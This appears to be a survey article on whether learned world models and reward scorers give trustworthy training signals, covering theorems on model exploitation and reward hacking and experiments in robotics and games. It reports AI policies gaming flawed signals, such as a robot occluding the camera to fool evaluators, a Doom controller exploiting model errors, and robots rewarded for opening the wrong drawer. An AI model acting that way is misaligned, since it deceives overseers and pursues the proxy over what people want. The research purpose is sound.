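# Can learned world models provide trustworthy training signals beyond human judgment?

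## How a learned model can supervise another system

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts the results of an action. Given a camera image of a table and a list of movements for a robot arm, it might output a video of the next few seconds or a compact numerical summary of the scene at the end. Developers use these predictions to train other AI systems because a predicted attempt takes far fewer resources than a real one and can't break anything. World models are also relevant to AI safety, where many methods for teaching AI systems what people want depend on people judging the output. Those judgments become unreliable when people can no longer tell good work from bad. A model trained on what actually happens in the world might still give correct feedback in those cases, but it might also contain errors that teach the other system bad behavior.

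Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found such errors with a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal position, guided only by images. They froze a trained world model and used it to train a planner, a network that proposes a sequence of movements and then revises it. For each proposal, the world model predicted the final scene, and another network estimated how many steps remained from there to the goal. Training pushed the planner toward proposals with low estimates. In some failures, the grasp missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm. The predicted scene received a low estimate, so training rewarded the failed grasp.

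A better planner cannot fix this, because the fault is in the world model it plans against. Sommer and Schilling instead ran the trained planner in the simulator, retrained the world model on the recorded failures, and then trained the planner again. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another (an arm that does nothing already passes 56% of these trials). They do not determine when the problem will return.

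The same mistake turns up in much larger models. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, the instruction describes a humanoid robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows a clean lift, probably because the training videos showed mostly successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain the problem more exactly in *World Models Dream of Success*. If the data contain only one action per situation, a model can fit every recorded outcome without learning what a different action would have done. They tested a released model that both controls a robot and predicts how well its actions will turn out. It completed 98.65% of its simulated tasks. But when given pairs of action sequences, one that worked and one that failed, it rated the working one higher about half the time, which is chance level.

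### Reinforcement learning and its terms

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then changes the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The *training signal* is the feedback that determines which behaviour the policy learns to repeat. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in reality or inside a world model. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which consequences count. Lengthening it from one step to a hundred lets a robot get credit for where a cube ends up, rather than only for closing its gripper.

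All this takes many attempts. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that policies first passed human level in games, competition mathematics and coding, where attempts are easy to run and quick to score. A robot's motors limit how fast it can move, a single trial in machine-learning engineering can take days, and a laboratory result can take months. Yang proposes training the policy mostly against a world model and using the real world only occasionally, to collect new data and check the results.

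A world model supplies consequences. The reward has to come from somewhere too, and often it comes from a *learned scorer*, a model that gives an outcome or an answer a number; a scorer used in training is usually called a reward model. (Yang uses "world model" for the two together. Here the words stay apart, for reasons that will become clear.)

Both kinds of model are exposed to *distribution shift*, meaning that the situations they are used in differ from those in their training data. Reinforcement learning itself causes this shift, because every update changes the policy's behavior and leads it into situations that the older recordings hardly cover. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors also accumulate in a video world model. The model builds each new stretch of video on frames it generated itself, so a small early error grows as the rollout goes on. The result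 is often a *hallucination*, a prediction that looks plausible but is false. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on video of 200 simulated tasks and found that hallucinations were concentrated where the data were sparse. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball would jump back into play after a point.

### Three uses of a learned model

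The most ambitious use of a learned model is as a practice environment. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot policy a starting image and an instruction. The policy outputs a short run of movements, a world model predicts the video that would follow, and the last frame of that video becomes the policy's next view of the scene. When the rollout ends, a separate learned scorer evaluates the whole video and either assigns the reward or doesn't. The algorithm compares several rollouts from the same start and makes the movements in those that scored above the group's average more likely. On four tasks with a real robot, this training raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over the starting policy.

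A learned model can also evaluate finished policies. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this role, in which the model helps to choose among policies or candidate actions, from training them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, let eight robot policies act inside a video model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then ran the same combinations on real robots. The predicted success rates were too low for every policy, but they put the policies in close to the right order. People, rather than the model, marked each predicted video as a success or a failure.

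Finally, a learned model can supply the reward. Google DeepMind (2017) described a system in which a neural network, the "reward predictor", replaced the environment's own rewards. About 900 pieces of feedback from a person were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. The system used no world model, and the reward predictor only scored the robot's behaviour.

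### Predicting and valuing

These arrangements mix two jobs that can fail separately. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) writes the value of a policy π in a form that shows the seam:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}_{T}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Here F is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less, and R is the reward for doing so, which expresses what the designer wants. F depends on how the world responds to actions (T), which a world model approximates. The failure is called *model exploitation* when a policy scores well because F is wrong, as with the cube, and *reward hacking* when it scores well because R is wrong.

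A perfect F does not fix a flawed R. Sommer and Schilling prove a version of this for world models that turn each image into a list of numbers. Planners commonly score a predicted scene by the straight-line distance between its numbers and the goal's. Stretching the numbers along any direction and adjusting the world model to match changes these distances but leaves every prediction exactly as accurate. With two equally perfect world models, a planner can therefore get different answers about which of two goals is nearer.

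A learned estimate of the steps remaining can guide a planner better than straight-line distance. In a test with two rooms joined by a doorway, a spot just behind the wall is nearby but takes many steps to reach. When goals were 100 steps away, a standard planner using straight-line distance succeeded in 13.3% of trials. With the same world model and the learned estimate, it succeeded in 73.0%. The learned estimate did not help with another world model, where the planner succeeded in 52.0% of trials using straight-line distance and 49.3% using the learned estimate.

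### What "beyond human judgment" can mean

A model that learned from people's judgments gives little reason to expect its own to be better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, also from 2017, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators see, but conceded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

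A model can also learn from measured outcomes, without relying on anyone's impression of the grasp. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, altered the movements partway through (a looser grip, an early release), ran the altered versions and recorded what happened. They then retrained world models on the recordings. On a physical arm, the share of failing attempts for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 90% to 33%. The fix was partial, and in simulation the retrained model improved on three of four groups of tasks but stayed at chance on the fourth. Still, a model can learn from more recorded outcomes than any person could watch.

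How far this helps depends on which human limit is at issue, and the phrase "beyond human judgment" covers three.

- People cannot perform the task but can see who won. Someone who cannot swim can still tell which swimmer touched the wall first. Go is like this: the rules settle the winner however strong the players are, and a policy can train on that result without any learned judge.
- People cannot predict the result but can measure it afterwards. Nobody can look at two tomato seedlings in April and say which will bear more, and in September a kitchen scale settles it. This is where a world model has most to offer, because past measurements exist to fit it to, and its forecast arrives before the harvest does.
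- People cannot tell whether the result is good even after seeing it. A driver pays a garage to replace a part, and the car runs just as it did before. Was the repair needed? The driver has the outcome in full view and still does not know. A world model could predict perfectly that the car will run, and that would not answer the question either.

In the garage case, no measurement exists of what matters, so a learned scorer must rely on someone's opinion or a proxy such as the absence of complaints. Better prediction can still help indirectly, for instance by estimating what would have happened if the driver had refused the repair, but someone would have to decide how to weigh that outcome against the bill.

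Research on this last limit is called *scalable oversight*, and it develops methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a good deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. The problem is how people without medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor. The paper proposes studying such problems with an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose tasks that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and experts grade the results only at the end. In a simplified trial that used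 known answers instead of experts, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on two sets of exam-style questions, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Some later proposals would use a world model in such oversight.

### What counts as a trustworthy signal

A training signal can be useful without being accurate in every respect, as long as it ranks policies in the right order. The Gemini team's video model underestimated every success rate but would still have picked out the strong policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its notion of safety on this ordering, requiring that a model never rank one policy above another that does better in reality. From here on, a signal is called trustworthy if it still ranks policies correctly *after* a policy has been optimised against it. As the next section explains,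 it is nearly impossible for an imperfect model to meet this condition strictly over a large enough range of policies, so the practical question is how closely a signal can approach it and for how long.

The video model ranked the eight Gemini policies after they had learned by imitating human operators, and none of them had trained against it. Their correct ranking is good evidence for using the model as an evaluator, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a policy spent weeks practising inside it.

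High accuracy on ordinary data does not close that gap. Suppose there are 1,000 possible grasps, of which 10 work. A world model recognises all 10 but wrongly predicts success for 20 of the 990 misses. It is right 98% of the time, but a policy trained against it will settle on grasps from the 30 it predicts will succeed, and two thirds of those are misses. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that accurate one-step predictions did not always go with good control. *Mismatched No More* (2021) warned that training may steer a policy towards the few states where an accurate model errs. Learned scorers have the same weakness. Developers usually test them on a fixed benchmark of answers, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the result can be misleading when the policy's own answers differ from those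 in the benchmark.

Even a test on the policy's own behaviour can miss flaws in a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned scorer called Robometer as the reward. Before training, Robometer scored the untrained policy's successes above its failures in 85% of pairs. But most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere. When the robot had instead opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training turned the weak attempts into high-scoring ones, which included both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, so the success rate alone would have hidden the problem. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward,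 success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

The pattern held on a physical arm, where the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the true record. In simulation, Robometer's scores rose more for the policies trained on Robometer (0.137) than for those trained on the true record (0.062), even though the policies trained on the true record succeeded at least as often and went to the wrong drawer far less.

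## What the theorems allow and rule out

The drawer experiments tested one scorer on one task. Theorems can cover every world model with a given amount of error, but their assumptions seldom hold in real systems.

### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma concerns a single fixed policy. If a world model is slightly wrong at each step, how far off can its estimate of the policy's total reward be? Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the sharpest possible version. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the rest of the notation is short:

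- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now.
- h = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. It is also the most that any policy can earn in total. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, and 0.99 gives 100.
- δ is the model's transition error, the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situation. The largest share means the worst case over every situation and action.
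- ρ is its reward error, the most by which it misjudges the reward for a step.

With V for the policy's true value and V̂ for the model's estimate, the original lemma reads

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Reward errors add up once per step, so the first term grows in proportion to the horizon h. Transition errors are worse because they carry over to later steps. If the model predicts the wrong position for a cube at step 3, the cube is still in the wrong place at step 50. The model can make a transition error at each of about h steps, and each error can distort the reward for about h steps, so the second term grows with the square of the horizon.

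This reasoning counts some errors more than once. A predicted rollout that has already parted from reality can't part from it again, but the old proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the shares add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, meaning the probability that prediction and reality still have in common. At least a fraction 1−δ of it survives each step, so at least (1−δ)^t remains after t steps. Summing over all steps gives

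$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\rho}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For a model with exact rewards and a transition error of 1%, the two bounds come out as follows.

| Horizon (and most reward obtainable) | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is ten times the largest possible reward, so it gives no information. The tight bound is informative, but it still allows a discouragingly large error. Lobel and Parr show that an error this large can occur in a world of only two situations. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for every step it holds a cube. The model predicts a perfect grip, but in reality the cube slips on 1% of steps and nobody picks it up again. At a horizon of 100, the model predicts a total reward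 of 100, but the arm earns about 50.

Many robot tasks give a reward only for success at the end. For these tasks, the overlap argument limits the error in the predicted success rate to 1−(1−δ)^T after T steps, where δ is the error per step. With a 1% error per step, the limit is about 40 percentage points after 50 steps.

The bound above applies to evaluating a given policy. When a policy is optimized in the model, its true return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the return of the best policy and overestimate the return of the one that training picks.

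### Why a wrong model reverses some ranking

A model can misjudge every value and still rank policies correctly, as the Gemini team's video model did. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with the ranking itself. A model T̂ is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{T}(\pi)>J_{T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

so that π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. The main theorem says that on any rich enough set of policies, such a pair exists for every model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly. (It leaves aside the empty case in which all policies have the same value.)

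The argument treats a policy as a set of dials that control how likely each action is in each situation. At any setting, the gradient of the true value is the direction of turning that raises it fastest, and the gradient of the model's predicted value is the direction that raises the prediction fastest. If these directions differ, some way of turning the dials raises the predicted value while lowering the true one. A small turn that way and an equally small turn the opposite way produce two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Such errors are ruled out only if the two gradients point the same way at every setting, though their lengths may differ. In that case, any change that raises one value also raises the other, and the two rankings are identical.

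The theorem also rules out a model that ranks good policies correctly and errs only among bad ones that training would never produce. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, so if the two gradients line up throughout a small patch of settings, they line up everywhere. A model with a wrong ranking anywhere therefore has reversed pairs in every patch. The near-optimal policies contain such a patch, because a very good policy is still good after each dial is turned slightly. The policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation also contain one.

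This argument holds regardless of why the two values differ. They may come from two world models or from two rewards, and in the second case the theorem is about reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had already proved that case with a different proof that works only for rewards. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

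That second reward is safe only because the robot has eight options, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, behavior that earns a higher reward can be worth less to the owner. Always cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for nearly every finite list of policies, some imperfect but safe reward exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for world models. Its counterexample is mild, though, because it uses three policies that every conceivable model ranks correctly, so no model can rank them differently, even harmlessly. Which finite lists are safe for which world models remains open.

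The same paper shows that for any case of model exploitation, there is a wrong reward that would cause the same reversal in the real world, but some reversals caused by a wrong reward cannot be caused by model error. For example, if a reward depends only on which of two buttons the policy presses, no error about what happens afterwards can change the ranking, but rewarding the wrong button reverses it completely.

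### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter. Suppose a designer can live with reversals up to some size ε and wants to exclude any in which reality prefers π by more than ε while the model prefers π′ by more than ε. For that to happen, the model's error on π and its error on π′ must together exceed 2ε. The simulation lemma caps each of them at the same number B, so there is no such reversal as long as B is at most ε. With exact rewards, the tight bound simplifies to

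$$B=\frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

Setting B equal to ε gives the quadratic equation h² − (1+ε)h + ε − ε/δ = 0, and its positive solution is the longest horizon at which the guarantee holds:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For ε = 1, a reversal worth one step's full reward, this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 0.01 is then safe up to a horizon of 11. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon about ninefold, to 101.

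The exchange rate is so poor partly because ε stays fixed while the total at stake grows. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates a fixed share p of the maximum, the same equation gives

$$h=1+\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\delta}$$

With p at one eleventh, the horizon is again 11 for an error of 0.01, but it rises to 1,001 for an error of 0.0001. Which version is appropriate depends on whether the number of tolerable mistakes grows in proportion to the task's length. It does for a warehouse that can accept losing one parcel in eleven, but not for a surgical robot that may make only one serious mistake in an operation, however long it lasts.

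The formula is exact in that some pair of models reaches the bound. One example has two grips, one that never slips and one that slips with probability δ at each step, and a model that swaps them. Most errors do less damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with the largest actual reversal in a world of three situations, at a horizon of 10. For two models found by computer search among random candidates, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. A third model, which mixed the true probabilities with 30% uniform guessing, produced no reversals in the family of policies examined, against a bound of 5.58.

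A bigger obstacle to using the formula is the error δ. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and defines δ as the worst error over all of them, including ones that the policy never reaches. A robot's world model takes in camera images, and nobody can check every possible image. A single large error makes δ large, however good the model's other predictions are. The model in which a cube attached itself to the arm after a missed grasp has a δ close to 1 for that reason alone. For δ = 1 the safe horizon is only 1 + ε, which is two steps for ε = 1.

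### A reversed pair is not yet a failure

The inversion theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the two policies may hardly differ, the reversal may be too small to measure, and training may never compare them. Skalse and colleagues likewise acknowledge that, for rewards, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition of hackability includes some harmless cases. For example, a reward for washing dishes undervalues a policy that solves climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't come across that policy.

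They are more worried about simple policies that do well in reality but earn only modest reward. A system may learn these first, leading its designers to trust the reward because it rises along with real performance. Real performance may then drop as training continues.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what an engineer would call failure. It starts from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under an existing base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, so this standard can be met. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a trained driver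 no worse than the average motorist passes even if the proxy kept it from becoming much better.

### Staying where the model is reliable

A guarantee does not have to cover every situation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how much a model overestimates a policy:

$$J_{\hat T}(\pi)-J_{T}(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}_{\hat T}(s,a)\,G(s,a)$$

F is the visit frequency from the earlier formula, but counted inside the model. G is the value of where the model predicts the action will lead, minus the value of where it would really lead. Errors in states the policy never visits in the model don't count, because F is zero there. Training the policy in the model gives more weight to errors that overestimate value, because it increases visits to states where G is large and positive.

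MOPO counters this by making doubtful places less rewarding. It is designed for offline learning, where a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. For every situation and action it needs an estimate u of the model's error, and it subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised score of any policy is at most its true value. Yu and colleagues use this to show that the trained policy is at least as good as any other policy π, minus 2λ times the estimated error that π would encounter over its own rollouts. The subtracted term should be small when π is the policy that made the recordings, because the model learned from the situations that policy encountered. When π is the best possible policy, the term is small only if the recordings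 cover what that policy does.

The theory requires a severe penalty. At a horizon of 100, λ is 99, and an estimated error of one percentage point cancels almost the whole reward for a step. In practice, designers tune λ by hand, and they have no error estimate u that is certain to be large enough. MOPO trains several networks and uses the largest spread that any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee for this estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes disagreement among the networks as a common alternative. But networks that all learned from recordings of successful grasps may agree on a false success, and the penalty is then small even though the error is large.

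*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts combinations of situation and action into known ones, where the model's error is provably below a limit, and unknown ones. A policy that enters the unknown region inside the model moves permanently to a state called HALT and receives a large negative reward. It therefore can't take a few risky steps and come back, as it can in MOPO.

Their analysis isolates what more computing cannot fix. With unlimited recordings from the same source and perfect planning, the trained policy can still fall short of the best one by up to

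$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\gamma^{\,\tau}\right]$$

where R_max is the largest reward for a step and τ is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the unknown region. At a horizon of 100 and with rewards between −1 and 1, the possible shortfall is about 73 if the best policy leaves known ground after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it does so after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no cleverer algorithm escapes this. For some tasks, every method that learns only from the recordings must lose nearly this much, since the recordings contain nothing about the part that matters. In their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot reached a score of 3,663 with recordings from a half-trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements.

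Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout at the edge of the reliable region, as MOReL does, but without the negative reward.

Pessimism makes the training signal more trustworthy by keeping the policy near recorded situations. This may limit its use for supervision beyond human judgment, because a new and better way of doing something may lie outside those situations. How far the policy can move beyond them depends on how well the model generalises. Neither guarantee requires the policy to copy the recordings, only that the model's error stays small in the situations the policy reaches. Both guarantees also take the reward as given, so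 a pessimistic policy can still pursue the wrong goal.

### Being right only about what matters

In Yu and colleagues' formula, a false prediction adds no error to the value estimate when the predicted situation is worth as much as the real one. For example, a model may get the scratches on a cube wrong and still give a perfect estimate of whether the arm will deliver it. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a standard for models. Planning algorithms repeat one calculation, the Bellman update, which adds the reward for the next step to the discounted value of wherever that step leads. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for given sets of policies and value estimates, if the Bellman update gives the same result with the model as with the world.

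Value equivalence is a useful standard because a model has limited capacity. Ordinary training fits all observed changes as closely as possible, and Grimm and colleagues prove that it can miss an available model that would have been exactly right for the purpose. In a small navigation game, a small catching game and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies than models trained for prediction, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle underlies MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

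But the guarantee covers only the policies and value estimates on the list, and training keeps producing new ones. As the list grows, fewer models qualify, and once it includes as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent value estimates as there are situations, only the true model does. Value equivalence therefore reduces the resources a model needs for a known range of uses, but does not make it safe under open-ended optimisation.

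Value equivalence also ties the model to one reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the benefit as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, but anyone using the model to check a policy may need those aspects. If the reward counts delivered parcels and doesn't penalize scratched doors, a value-equivalent model need not predict scratches, so its predictions can show a supervisor clean doors even when the policy would scratch them.

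### When the reward is learned

The same arithmetic applies to a learned scorer. Its error on a policy is the average of its errors on each outcome, weighted by how often the policy produces that outcome. Developers usually know only the average error on their test data. As with the 1,000 possible grasps, that average can be low even if the scorer is badly wrong about the outcomes a policy will settle on. If a scorer is off by 0.001 points on average over a million recorded answers, all of that error could come from 100 answers, each overrated by 10 points.

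A low average error in the learned reward is enough only if the policy stays close to the data. If the policy never gives any answer more than C times as often as it appears in the data, the reward's average error on the policy's answers is at most C times its average error on the data. For the policy that gives only the 100 overrated answers, C is 10,000. This limit is the earlier coverage condition applied to rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and validating the result before deployment.

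Developers of language models try to limit the movement with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy P and the starting policy Q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and training subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, so it does not cap the ratio for any single answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when this loophole is fatal. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the scorer's error, and everything turns on how rare very large values of X are. In a light-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, extreme values become rare extremely fast. In a heavy-tailed one they thin out slowly, as the sizes of cities do.

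With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than before. Suppose the starting policy gives an answer overrated by more than t with probability 1/t². Raising that probability to 5/t adds at least about 5 to the average reward. For t = 1,000, the new policy gives such answers 0.5% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.04. For t = 1,000,000, the frequency is 0.0005% and the KL divergence about 0.00007, but the gain is still at least about 5. The same gain therefore takes less KL divergence as the overrated answers become rarer and more extreme. With normally distributed errors, it takes more as t rises, and the change soon stops being worthwhile.

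Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the policy more and more useful. They tested two reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. A search for text that the larger model overrates found little. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. These results ease the concern about heavy tails in these two models, but they give less reason to think the positive theorem applies, because the errors are probably not independent of usefulness. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes different errors on thorough answers than on curt ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training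 on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

Like the inversion theorem, their theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence, which some developers use. Once the reward is high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare overrated answers more extreme, and stay under the cap by letting the quality of its other answers slip.

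If a scorer has a maximum score, it can't overrate any answer without limit, which rules out catastrophic reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking remains possible. For example, a scorer that outputs only yes or no still misleads a robot if it outputs yes for the wrong drawer.

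## Experiments with world models where the truth is known

The theorems limit how far a wrong world model could mislead a policy, but only experiments can measure the actual effect. The experimenter needs to know what would really have happened, which is hard to find out with a physical robot because nobody can return every object to its exact position and try again.

Many researchers therefore use a simulator, such as a video game or a physics engine, in place of the real world and train the world model on recordings of it. They can then start the simulator and the world model from the same situation and give them the same actions, as often as they like. A policy's "real" score is its score in the simulator. The difference between that score and its score in the world model is the model's error on that policy, apart from sampling noise.

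Liu and colleagues used this design to test whether world models rank policies correctly. They saved a robot policy at several stages of training and ran each version in a physics simulator and in several world models, from matched starting positions. Two ordinary world models overestimated success, especially for the weakest versions. Such uneven errors shrink the differences that a ranking depends on. Their own model, GroundedDream, made predictions that were closer to the simulator's results.

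A game engine is also easier for a world model to learn than a real environment such as a kitchen, so a method that succeeds in these experiments may still fail outside them. A method that fails in these experiments is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

### A learned game with a flaw in it

The best-known early case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a game based on Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

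In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The recordings of random play contained little that resembled these movements, and the controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that led to wrong predictions.

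Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem with randomness. The world model assigns probabilities to several possible next scenes, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the simulation samples the less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
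| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers at the top of the table, which were near-perfect in the simulation, had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters almost never fired, and almost any behavior got a top score. At higher temperatures, they shot fireballs unpredictably, so no trick worked reliably.

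The added noise made the world model's errors harder for the controller to exploit, but it did not make the model more accurate, and too much noise made the game too hard to learn. Finding the right amount also required scores from the real game. Choosing by the score in the world model would have led to a temperature of 0.10, which gave the worst controller of the five.

### MuZero, and what its model can judge

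A year later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which achieved superhuman play by planning with a model it had learned. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had planned with the actual rules of each game. Given a position and a possible move, MuZero's model predicts the immediate reward, the likely winner and the moves that a search would favor next. Before each real move, MuZero uses the model to explore 800 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones.

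MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether a longer search would expose errors in MuZero's learned model. MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. With up to 10 seconds, it still gained as much from search as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. This is good evidence that heavy optimization against a learned model does not always lead to exploitation of the model's errors. In Atari games, search helped much less, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 continuations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

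MuZero avoided the Doom controller's problem for three reasons. The Doom model learned from random play and then stayed fixed, while MuZero kept playing the real game and training its model on the results. The rules of Go also determined the true winner of every game. Finally, MuZero never had to rely on a long prediction, because it saw the real board after each move and planned again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. It found only small differences between predicted and real returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, and gives the short horizon as a probable reason.

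MuZero can succeed even if its model cannot accurately judge every policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared predicted rewards with real ones for 80 MuZero agents trained on three simpler games: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and Atari's Breakout. For the policy that had gathered the training data, the model's predictions were nearly exact one or two steps ahead and worsened steadily after that.

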